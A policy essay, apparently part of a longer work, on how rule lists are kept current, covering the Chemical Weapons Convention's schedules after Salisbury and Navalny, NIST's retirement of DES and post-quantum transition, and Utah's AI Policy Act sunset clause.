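Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention allows. The allowed purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons;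 military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

The drafters listed only the allowed purposes. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, the convention never defines "chemical weapons purposes", so it covers new ways of harming people with chemicals without amendment. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the purpose its holder claims. A waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine, but a government with tonnes of nerve agent could not plausibly say it was for medical research.

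The annex contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their ingredients that have few or no other uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely. Under Article II, the schedules exist for verification, so an agent missing from them is still illegal as a weapon, but the OPCW does much less to monitor it.

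| | Agent on Schedule 1 | Agent on no schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Using it as a weapon | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Making or storing it for that purpose | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Making it to test gas masks | Allowed in small quantities at declared sites | Allowed, if the type and quantity fit that purpose |
| Yearly declarations and routine inspections | Required, except for laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Only for plants that make it in bulk |
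| Transfer to another member | The OPCW must be told | No notice needed |

Chemistry World gives chlorine as an example. It is on no schedule, but its use as a weapon in Syria broke the convention.

### Why the drafters used both

If the convention prohibited only listed chemicals, a weapons chemist could make a legal weapon by slightly altering a listed molecule, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay under published limits. The convention still needs the list because thousands of ordinary factories handle toxic substances, and with only a general ban, inspectors would not know where to start and factory managers would not know what to report.

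With both, an outdated list weakens monitoring but does not make a new weapon legal. The list can therefore be precise enough for factories to follow, since the general ban covers whatever it misses. The American computer export controls had a similar pair of rules: a speed threshold, and a power to block any sale to a weapons programme. The pairing works only if the list does not define the main duty. (In the EU AI Act, by contrast, an amendable annex helps decide which systems are high-risk at all.)

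The drafters used the same idea in defining a weapons factory. The definition covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals and plants that make any other chemical with weapons potential and no allowed use above one tonne a year. The second part is a residual category, an entry that covers what the rest of a list leaves out.

*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) attributes the treaty's resilience to the combination of a ban defined by purpose and a list that members can amend. However, the list did not change for 23 years, so until recently there was little evidence for the second part of that claim.

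### How members change the list

Amending the body of the convention is very difficult. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every country that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

The drafters created a simplified procedure for administrative and technical matters in the annexes, including all changes to the schedules. The US government's copy of the rules, *Article XV Amendments*, sets out the steps:

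1. A member country sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly forwards it to all members and the Executive Council.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General reports on the proposal's likely consequences.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If nobody does, it becomes the decision.
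5. If any member objects, the Conference decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough.
6. The Director-General notifies members of the decision. A change binds all of them 180 days later, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

The deadlines in steps 2 and 3 run at the same time, so an unopposed proposal should take about a year, half of which is the final waiting period.

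### Salisbury and the first change

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Dawn Sturgess later died after spraying herself, in nearby Amesbury, from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

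A broad entry in Schedule 2 covered some Novichoks but not the one used in Salisbury, and Schedule 1 included none of them, although the agents were decades old. The list was out of date mainly because the governments that knew about the problem had reasons not to mention it. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but did not ask for their inclusion because they feared exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the agents in 2011 but found nothing they could verify.

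| Date | Step | Months after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose two additions | 7 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends their proposal | 10 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts two sets of additions | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | The additions take effect | 27 |

No one made a formal proposal in the first seven months. Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. But only a member country can make a proposal, and Kelle writes that those calling for one did not fully appreciate this.

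Russia submitted its own five additions on 29 November 2018. The Council voted against them the following February, largely because the Secretariat had concluded that one of the five groups did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. In April, Russia objected to the Council's recommendation of the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference.

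Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the three Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, in separate decisions. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the two Western additions, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the modified Russian ones. Without the objections, the Western proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did. In return for the delay, the list gained some Russian entries that the Western text lacked, and Russia joined a consensus on listing the kind of agent it had been accused of using.

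The drafters had planned how to change the list but not what members should do afterwards. The convention's deadline for declaring existing facilities ran from the day a country joined, so it did not suit chemicals added later. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) derived a new deadline of 2 October 2020 from the schedule for yearly declarations. Members did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia had announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the demolition was finished by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site.

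### The next unlisted agent

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. OPCW (2020) reported that the agent resembled the chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. The case illustrates the usual objection that lists lag behind invention. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

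Members can reduce the lag by listing whole families of related chemicals. The Western proposal described two families so broadly that, by Kelle's estimate, they contained at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad text might include substances of fairly low toxicity. The burden on industry was small, however, because the scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of the families they reviewed. Broad entries would be harder to justify for chemicals that factories need.

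One of the Russian additions named a single chemical. Four months before Navalny's poisoning, Costanzi and Koblentz urged members to replace that entry with one covering a family of related chemicals, so that nobody could evade it by using a close variant.

Family entries are harder to use. A customs officer can look up a name but may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar molecule belongs to a family. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a proposal for software that would let people without chemical training make that check.

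A better list would probably not have protected Navalny. Governments negotiating the convention in the 1980s were mainly concerned with war between states. Armies need large stocks, which require factories that inspectors can find. Inspectors are unlikely to find the small amount needed for an assassination, and a government planning a murder will not declare the poison. The general ban covered assassination without amendment, but routine inspection still works best against the large stocks needed for war.

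### Proving purpose

One weakness of the general ban is that inspectors can identify a chemical more easily than an intention. The test of type and quantity helps most with agents that have no peaceful use, since a stock of one is strong evidence of intent. It helps much less with chlorine, which industry uses in bulk.

Once someone has been poisoned, the poison's purpose is usually clear, and the dispute is about who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia about Navalny. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address them. These countries have so far not asked for a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, which lets one member demand an inspection of another's territory. Kelle doubts that it would have produced more than circumstantial evidence.

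States can also dispute what an open rule covers. Two years after Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, five European governments said that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. Russia denied it and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports Russia's reasoning that only the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons should regulate toxins.

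The text gives this argument little support. Article II covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and Schedule 1 has listed two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the beginning. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) concludes that both treaties apply, and explains that the five governments chose the chemical weapons treaty because the biological weapons treaty has no system for checking compliance. It also notes that many toxins are on no schedule and so escape routine inspection, especially in small quantities.

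Kelle recommended that members formally reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. This would make arguments about the scope of the ban harder to sustain, though it would not help prove anyone's intention.

### Silence as consent at sea

The rule that a proposal passes if nobody objects is a strict form of tacit acceptance, which governments had already used for ship safety. Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the members, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it, so governments could delay an amendment they didn't oppose by failing to act. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, says that as membership grew, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original treaty had needed to take effect, which caused long delays.

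Members of the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) meant to keep it current with regular amendments but could not bring these into force in a reasonable time, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. In 1974 they replaced the whole convention with a new text that included the agreed amendments and a new amendment procedure. The new convention did not take effect until May 1980.

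Under the 1974 SOLAS rules, governments adopt a technical amendment at a meeting and set a period for members to object, normally two years and at least one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the members object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for the countries that objected. The same procedure covers technical codes that the treaty makes compulsory, such as the one on life-saving appliances, which governments amended in May 2014 (text in UK Government, 2020). The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic works in much the same way.

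Amendments can now take effect in as little as 18 months. i-law lists a set from June 2015 that took effect in July 2017, and one from May 2018 that took effect on 1 January 2020, about 20 months later. A set from May 2016 also took effect that day, after more than three and a half years. The longer wait was due to governments choosing a common date for several sets, not to missing acceptances.

### What silence does to consent

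Tacit acceptance can give a country new duties that its parliament never voted on. The Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) that members did not need to ratify the new chemical entries. A country may also stay silent only because its small foreign ministry has not studied the proposal.

A country's silence can count as consent partly because the country accepted this procedure when it joined the chemical convention. The convention also limits the effect of silence. Members must acknowledge a recommendation within ten days, so a government can't easily claim that it never received one. The simplified procedure cannot change the rules on challenge inspections, and a single objection sends a proposal to the Conference.

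Amendments are harder to block under SOLAS than under the chemical convention, and one country cannot do it alone, but a country that objects is not bound by the change. Under the chemical convention, a country that loses the vote in the Conference is bound anyway. An opt-out would make little sense there, because the country most likely to use it would be the one inspectors most needed to visit.

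National parliaments still have a role after the decision. In its guidance, the OPCW told members to review their laws and put the new entries into effect through their constitutional processes. By then the country is already bound by international law, and its legislators can decide only how to comply.

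## Cryptographic standards: replacement planned before failure

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left their schedules unchanged for 23 years and amended them only after an attack. Cryptographers expect every cipher to fail one day, so they try to have the next one ready before attackers defeat the current one. (A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.) The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, writes cryptographic standards that bind federal agencies and guide much of the world's industry. It now publishes end dates for methods that nobody has yet broken in practice. NIST was slow to adopt this approach. It kept its first standard cipher in force for almost seven years after a public demonstration showed that the cipher was too weak.

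### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1977 NIST's forerunner, the National Bureau of Standards, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified federal data. The sender and receiver share a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An attacker who can guess part of a message can try keys until the decrypted message contains the expected words. DES was safe only while nobody could afford the computers needed for that search.

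The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. The Bureau thought this too pessimistic, but it promised to review the standard every five years, and those reviews should have revealed when such a machine became affordable.

DES was renewed at every review. The Bureau reaffirmed it in 1983 and again in 1988, when banks had already built it into their equipment. In August 1993 the engineer Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. NIST renewed DES that December and said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a key in 56 hours and would have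 needed about nine days to try every possible key.

NIST's *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) proposed renewing the standard again on 15 January. Four days later the same machine, helped by volunteers' computers across the internet, found a DES key in just over 22 hours. NIST announced the renewal anyway that November.

The 1999 decision was more careful than it looks, because it allowed plain DES only in older systems and preferred Triple DES everywhere else. Triple DES encrypts a block of data with one key, decrypts it with a second and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, so new equipment could still work with old. The reviewers' mistake was having no successor ready in 1988 and 1993, when they could only renew DES or leave its users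 with nothing. They had to review the standard every five years, but nobody had a duty to prepare a replacement between reviews.

NIST (2005) withdrew DES because it no longer gave federal data enough protection. NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) gave products that relied on it two more years. Triple DES lasted much longer, although it shared the weakness of DES's 64-bit blocks. In 2016, French researchers showed that an eavesdropper who recorded about 785 gigabytes of traffic encrypted under one key could recover a login cookie. NIST stopped allowing new encryption with Triple DES after 2023.

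### An open competition for the successor

NIST began looking for a replacement in January 1997. It asked for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and a choice of 128-, 192- or 256-bit keys, whose designers would publish every detail and charge no royalties. Fifteen designs qualified. Over the next two years, cryptographers, including the rival teams, attacked them in public, and NIST reduced the field to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

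The National Security Agency (NSA) had advised on DES in secret, and critics wondered whether it had wanted a cipher it could break. The open process for AES addressed that suspicion, because anyone could read the attacks and judge how well the design had held up.

AES has room for parameter changes, so a user who worries about faster computers can move to a longer key under the same standard. The 1998 machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every key of even the shortest length, 128 bits.

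### A status and a date for each key length

Since 2011, NIST's Special Publication 800-131A has given each algorithm and key length a status for each use. "Acceptable" means NIST knows of no security risk. "Deprecated" means agencies may still use the method but must accept some risk. "Disallowed" means they may not use it. "Legacy use" means they may read old files or check old signatures with a method they may no longer use for new ones. An algorithm passes through these stages over several years, whereas a statute with an expiry date usually lapses on a single day.

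NIST compares methods by "security strength". A strength of 112 bits means the best known attack needs about 2¹¹² operations. RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography, needs much longer keys than AES for the same strength, because there are better ways to attack it than trying every key. A 2,048-bit RSA key has a strength of about 112 bits. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, notes that a 2024 NIST draft would raise the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits.

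| Method | Acceptable | Deprecated | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signatures, 1,024-bit key | Until 2010 | 2011–2013 | After 2013 |
| Triple DES encryption, three keys | Until 2019 | 2019–2023 | After 2023 |
| RSA signatures, 2,048 bits or more | Until 2030 | 2031–2035 | After 2035 |
| AES, any key length | No end date | – | – |

NIST disallowed new RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, before researchers had publicly factored an RSA number of that size. Even in 2020, the largest they had publicly factored had 829 bits. DES, by contrast, was publicly broken before NIST withdrew it.

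The dates matter to buyers as well as agencies. A hospital choosing equipment in 2026 that it will use for 12 years can see that anything limited to RSA will still be in use after RSA's end date. In *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), Dustin Moody, the NIST mathematician who heads the work on replacements, says that knowing whether a method will be forbidden or allowed at the user's own risk helps an organisation plan.

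### Cryptographic agility

An end date is of little use if engineers cannot remove the old method from their products. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the capabilities needed to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping systems secure and running. A cryptographically agile product labels each message with the algorithm that produced it, so the receiver can read it correctly. Its data fields have room for longer keys and signatures, and its maker can update it after sale. To replace an algorithm, the owner also needs an inventory of where it is used.

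Agile products must also be able to refuse old algorithms, because an attacker can exploit the flexibility that lets two machines agree on a new algorithm to make them use an old one. In the 1990s American export rules limited the strength of encryption in products sold abroad, so developers built web servers to accept weak 512-bit RSA keys. Many servers still accepted them in 2015, long after the rules had ended. Researchers found that an attacker on the network could trick a browser and a server into using such a key and then break it within hours.

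Some equipment can't switch to new cryptography, for example because the maker fixed its signature-checking key in a chip. The NSA now tells operators of sensitive government systems to identify such equipment. It also warns that some devices on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### Faster computers and quantum computers

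DES failed because one parameter changed, the speed of computers, and longer keys restored the margin of safety. Longer keys have also protected RSA against ordinary computers. An RSA key is safe as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the best known attack about four billion times harder.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that computes with the states of quantum particles, could efficiently factor the large numbers that RSA relies on. Doubling the length of the key makes Shor's method take only about eight times as long, so no key that people could conveniently use would restore the security margin. The method also defeats elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. This is a category change because the standards had assumed that factoring and a related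 problem were hard on any computer. Users need new methods built on different mathematics.

AES would need at most a parameter change to withstand quantum computers. Another quantum method, found by Lov Grover in 1996, reduces the search of 2¹²⁸ keys to about 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack is impractical because these steps mostly have to run one after another, and a 256-bit key would restore the original margin anyway. According to slides by NIST official Regenscheid (2026), NIST will continue to approve AES and similar methods with a strength of at least 128 bits.

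Nobody has built a quantum computer able to break RSA, but waiting for one before replacing RSA would be risky because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports NIST's estimate that earlier changes of algorithm took 10 to 20 years. The Canadian researcher Michele Mosca added the time needed to switch to the time records must stay secret. An organisation that needs 15 years to switch and must keep its records secret for 10 years after that is already too late if a capable quantum computer arrives within 25 years.

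### Choosing the post-quantum standards

NIST repeated the AES approach for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. It published the call in December 2016 and received 82 entries, 69 of which met the requirements. Public attack was again the main test, and in 2022 researchers broke two schemes that had survived years of study. Early that year the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme among the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging keys, in about an hour on a single processor core.

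NIST (2024) released the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. The third standard, SLH-DSA, makes slower and bulkier signatures but relies on hash functions, so it would still be available if someone found a good attack on lattices. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. NIST thus prepared for its first choice to fail, whereas Utah's lawmakers had backed one signature technique and the Orange Book had used a single set of classes.

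Researchers have since used AI systems to attack candidate standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI developer Anthropic used a Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, another candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing could hardly be better, because standards bodies are still choosing the new methods and can easily drop weak ones.

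*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) made the end dates for the old methods final in October 2026. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The November 2024 draft would have deprecated only keys with 112 bits of strength after 2030 and kept stronger ones fully approved until 2035. The final version deprecates every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The draft's distinction made sense against faster ordinary computers, but a quantum computer would break the longer keys almost as easily as the shorter ones.

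An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems, which must use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Agencies do not look ready. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites an October report in which GAO found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations. Agencies need staff, money and inventories, as well as published dates, to complete the change on time.

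### November and December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack is much slower against these standards than older attacks are. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block in the lattice, but the two standards gain strength by adding more blocks of a fixed size. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the cryptography they replace with far less effort. It also urged NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics.

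On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. The warning came 30 days before a rule takes effect requiring new purchases for these systems to use such algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other federal offices disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

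NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that, after assessing Anthropic's published research, it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in view of AI's progress. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and have brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

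NIST prepared the new standards mainly to protect against quantum computers, but they are also the remedy for weaknesses that AI found. Because NIST finished them early, organisations now have replacements to move to.

### Which of these conditions AI safety standards meet

Cryptographers could plan the retirement of DES because its failure was easy to demonstrate. Once someone announces a DES key, anyone can check it by decrypting the message. Green makes a similar point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) about the attack on HAWK, which others can check by running the code. A modest speed-up to an attack that remains impractical is much harder to verify.

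The December discoveries show how much depends on publishing which algorithms are weak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticizes the government for not naming them and the experts who could explain for keeping quiet. The secrecy gives defenders time, but system administrators can't tell which entries in NIST's tables are no longer valid.

AI safety standards can be tested this way only in part. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, others can repeat the attempt. But after the developer blocks that request, nobody knows how many similar ones still work. Cryptographers can also estimate how much computation the best known attack on an unbroken cipher needs, and project when computers will be capable of it. Nobody has a comparable figure for how close an AI model is to causing serious harm. Regulators use training compute instead, which doesn't measure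 that.

Most users of cryptography also share an adversary. A bank, its customers and its competitors all want the cipher to be secure, and none of them gains by designing a product to barely meet the standard, as Nvidia did with its export chips. Intelligence agencies are the exception. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that it contained a back door, and NIST dropped it the next year.

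AI developers have a reason to prefer lenient safety tests, since they pay for the tests while other people bear much of the harm if the tests are too weak. Their interests align better with the public's on misuse by outsiders, and two fierce competitors issued a joint statement on the cryptographic weaknesses.

AES could replace DES because both take a key and a block of data and return an encrypted block. Engineers still had to adjust for the larger blocks, and post-quantum signatures will require more work. Regenscheid lists an ML-DSA signature of 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for RSA with a 3,072-bit key. Regulators who give up a compute threshold have no agreed replacement, and the candidates, such as capability tests or spending limits, would cover different companies.

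NIST chose AES through a public competition that lasted years, and a standards body could run something similar for safety tests. It could also copy NIST's status tables by marking a test as deprecated once every leading model passes it, and setting a date after which developers may not rely on it. Such a test no longer distinguishes safer models from riskier ones, and a standards body can observe this without agreeing on a definition of safety. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than NIST's because a new generation of models arrives within months, but a few dozen developers can change a test far more quickly than the whole internet can change its cryptography.

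## Utah's AI law and the record of sunset clauses

NIST usually has a successor ready before it retires an algorithm, but a legislature can put an end date on a law without knowing what should replace it. Utah's legislators did this in 2024 with one of the first American statutes on generative AI. They had to decide within a year whether to renew it, and they face a second deadline in 2027.

### The Act of 2024

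The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act on 13 March 2024, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), and it took effect on 1 May. The enacted text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), added two sets of provisions to different parts of the state code.

The first set protects consumers. The law defined generative AI as a system that is trained on data, "interacts with a person using text, audio, or visual communication", and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. Anyone who used such a system in dealings covered by the state's consumer protection laws had to say so if the other person asked. People in licensed occupations had to disclose it prominently without being asked. The state could fine offenders up to $2,500 per violation. A business could not defend itself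 by arguing that the AI had made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act.

The second set created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a "learning laboratory", a programme that studies chosen topics and reports to a legislative committee by 30 November each year. A company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The agreement could relax penalties for up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length, in return for limits on the product's use. The office could also remove a company from the programme at any time, for any reason.

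The Act's sunset clause repealed one chapter on 1 May 2025, a year after the Act took effect. That chapter covered only the office and the laboratory. The disclosure duties were elsewhere in the code and had no expiry date, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* treats the whole Act as due to expire.

The two parts also defined their subject differently. The office's chapter defined AI as any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment, which covers an agent whether or not it talks to anyone. So the legislators put the expiry date on the part whose definition fits agents and left the part defined around conversation permanent.

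### The first deadline

The Utah Office of AI Policy had about six months to work before its first report. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists a survey of licensed professionals, in which about 5% of therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, and one mitigation agreement, with the mental health chatbot company ElizaChat. The first pilot therefore could not have produced much evidence by the time legislators had to decide whether to keep the office.

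The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) kept the chapter in force by moving its repeal date to 1 July 2027, and made no other change. AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025) dates the bill to 24 February 2025 and its enactment to 25 March. The bill would ordinarily have taken effect on 7 May, six days after the chapter was due to lapse, so the drafters provided for it to take effect on the governor's approval if two-thirds of each house voted for it.

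A second bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), made the same extension and rewrote the disclosure duties. A seller now has to disclose AI use only in response to a "clear and unambiguous request". A licensed professional has to disclose it without being asked only in a "high-risk" interaction, such as one that collects health data or gives advice people might rely on for a major decision. The bill also protects a business from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout.

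The disclosure duties were not about to expire, so the deadline did not force this rewrite. The office is a standing body with a duty to recommend legislation, and it lists the bill among the laws it supported. Its role explains the change at least as well as the sunset clause does.

### An agent that acts without conversing

The 2025 rewrite also changed the definition of generative AI, which now covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". An earlier version of the bill used "communication" instead of "conversation".

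Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent. A customer fills in a form, the agent checks the order and the returned goods, and the customer gets a standard email refusing the refund. Under the 2024 wording, a lawyer could argue that the agent had interacted with the customer by text. Under the 2025 wording, the agent probably doesn't count as generative AI, because it wasn't designed to simulate conversation. If the customer asks whether a person made the decision, this law doesn't require the shop to answer.

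The clause that rules out blaming the AI has the same gap. Its drafters foresaw that an AI might act unlawfully as well as make unlawful statements, but they used the same defined term, which now covers only systems built for conversation. The practical loss is probably small, because the chapter leaves other legal remedies in place and a shop that wrongly keeps a customer's money would struggle to persuade a court that its software was to blame.

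The traveller's booking agent converses with its user, so it meets the definition. But the general duty now falls on suppliers, and a customer's agent that calls a hotel clerk is acting for a buyer. Legislators kept the conversation test when they amended the chapter in 2026 (Utah Code, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### Permissions that expire

Utah has mainly used its mitigation agreements to deal with AI that takes actions. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) required the office to audit participants regularly and allowed two extensions instead of one, so an agreement can last three years. It did not change the 2027 repeal date.

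Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's AI renews routine prescriptions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the pilots work. At first, a doctor reviews each refill before it reaches a pharmacist. Once the system meets its benchmarks, it can send refills directly. The threshold for that stage was originally 250 prescriptions in total, but the office raised it to 250 within each group of medicines. In another pilot, Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams, and two doctors must approve every one in the first stage. Nolla can apply for lighter review only if its AI agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

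The first term of an agreement cannot exceed 12 months, and the office has to decide on any extension. If the office does nothing, the company loses its permission and the ordinary rule protects the patient again. By contrast, consumers lose an expiring law's protection if no one acts to renew it.

### Older sunset clauses

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect between telephones, and the other, section 215, allowed orders for business records. Congress extended these two, and a related power from 2004, four times between 2009 and 2011 without changing them.

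The renewal deadlines led to reform, but only after leaked documents revealed in 2013 that the NSA was using section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, they lapsed briefly before Congress restored them with a ban on bulk collection. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before then. The House had passed a renewal bill four days before the lapse, but the Senate did not pass its amended version until May. President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never agreed on a text.

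By contrast, Congress made the internet tax moratorium permanent in 2016. In 1998 it had barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, and it then renewed the ban repeatedly, once after a gap of more than a year. The renewals did help with one problem of definition. The 1998 text excluded telecommunications services from "internet access", which suited dial-up users. Some states then taxed faster DSL connections as telecommunications, so Congress revised the wording in the 2004 and 2007 renewals.

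States have also applied sunset dates to their own agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976 and about 35 states followed, but around a dozen had repealed or suspended their reviews by 1990. Texas still runs one of the most active programmes. It has kept about four in five of the bodies it reviewed, closed roughly 40 outright and merged about 50 into others. Even when an agency survives, the review often changes how it works.

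### The arguments over expiry

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), treats a temporary law as one stage in a longer decision. Legislators with poor information can act now and decide again when they know more. The deadline also gives them leverage over an agency that wants to keep its powers. This argument suits AI well if somebody collects the information between the two votes. Utah's office had to report every year, but the sunset clause set no criteria for renewing it.

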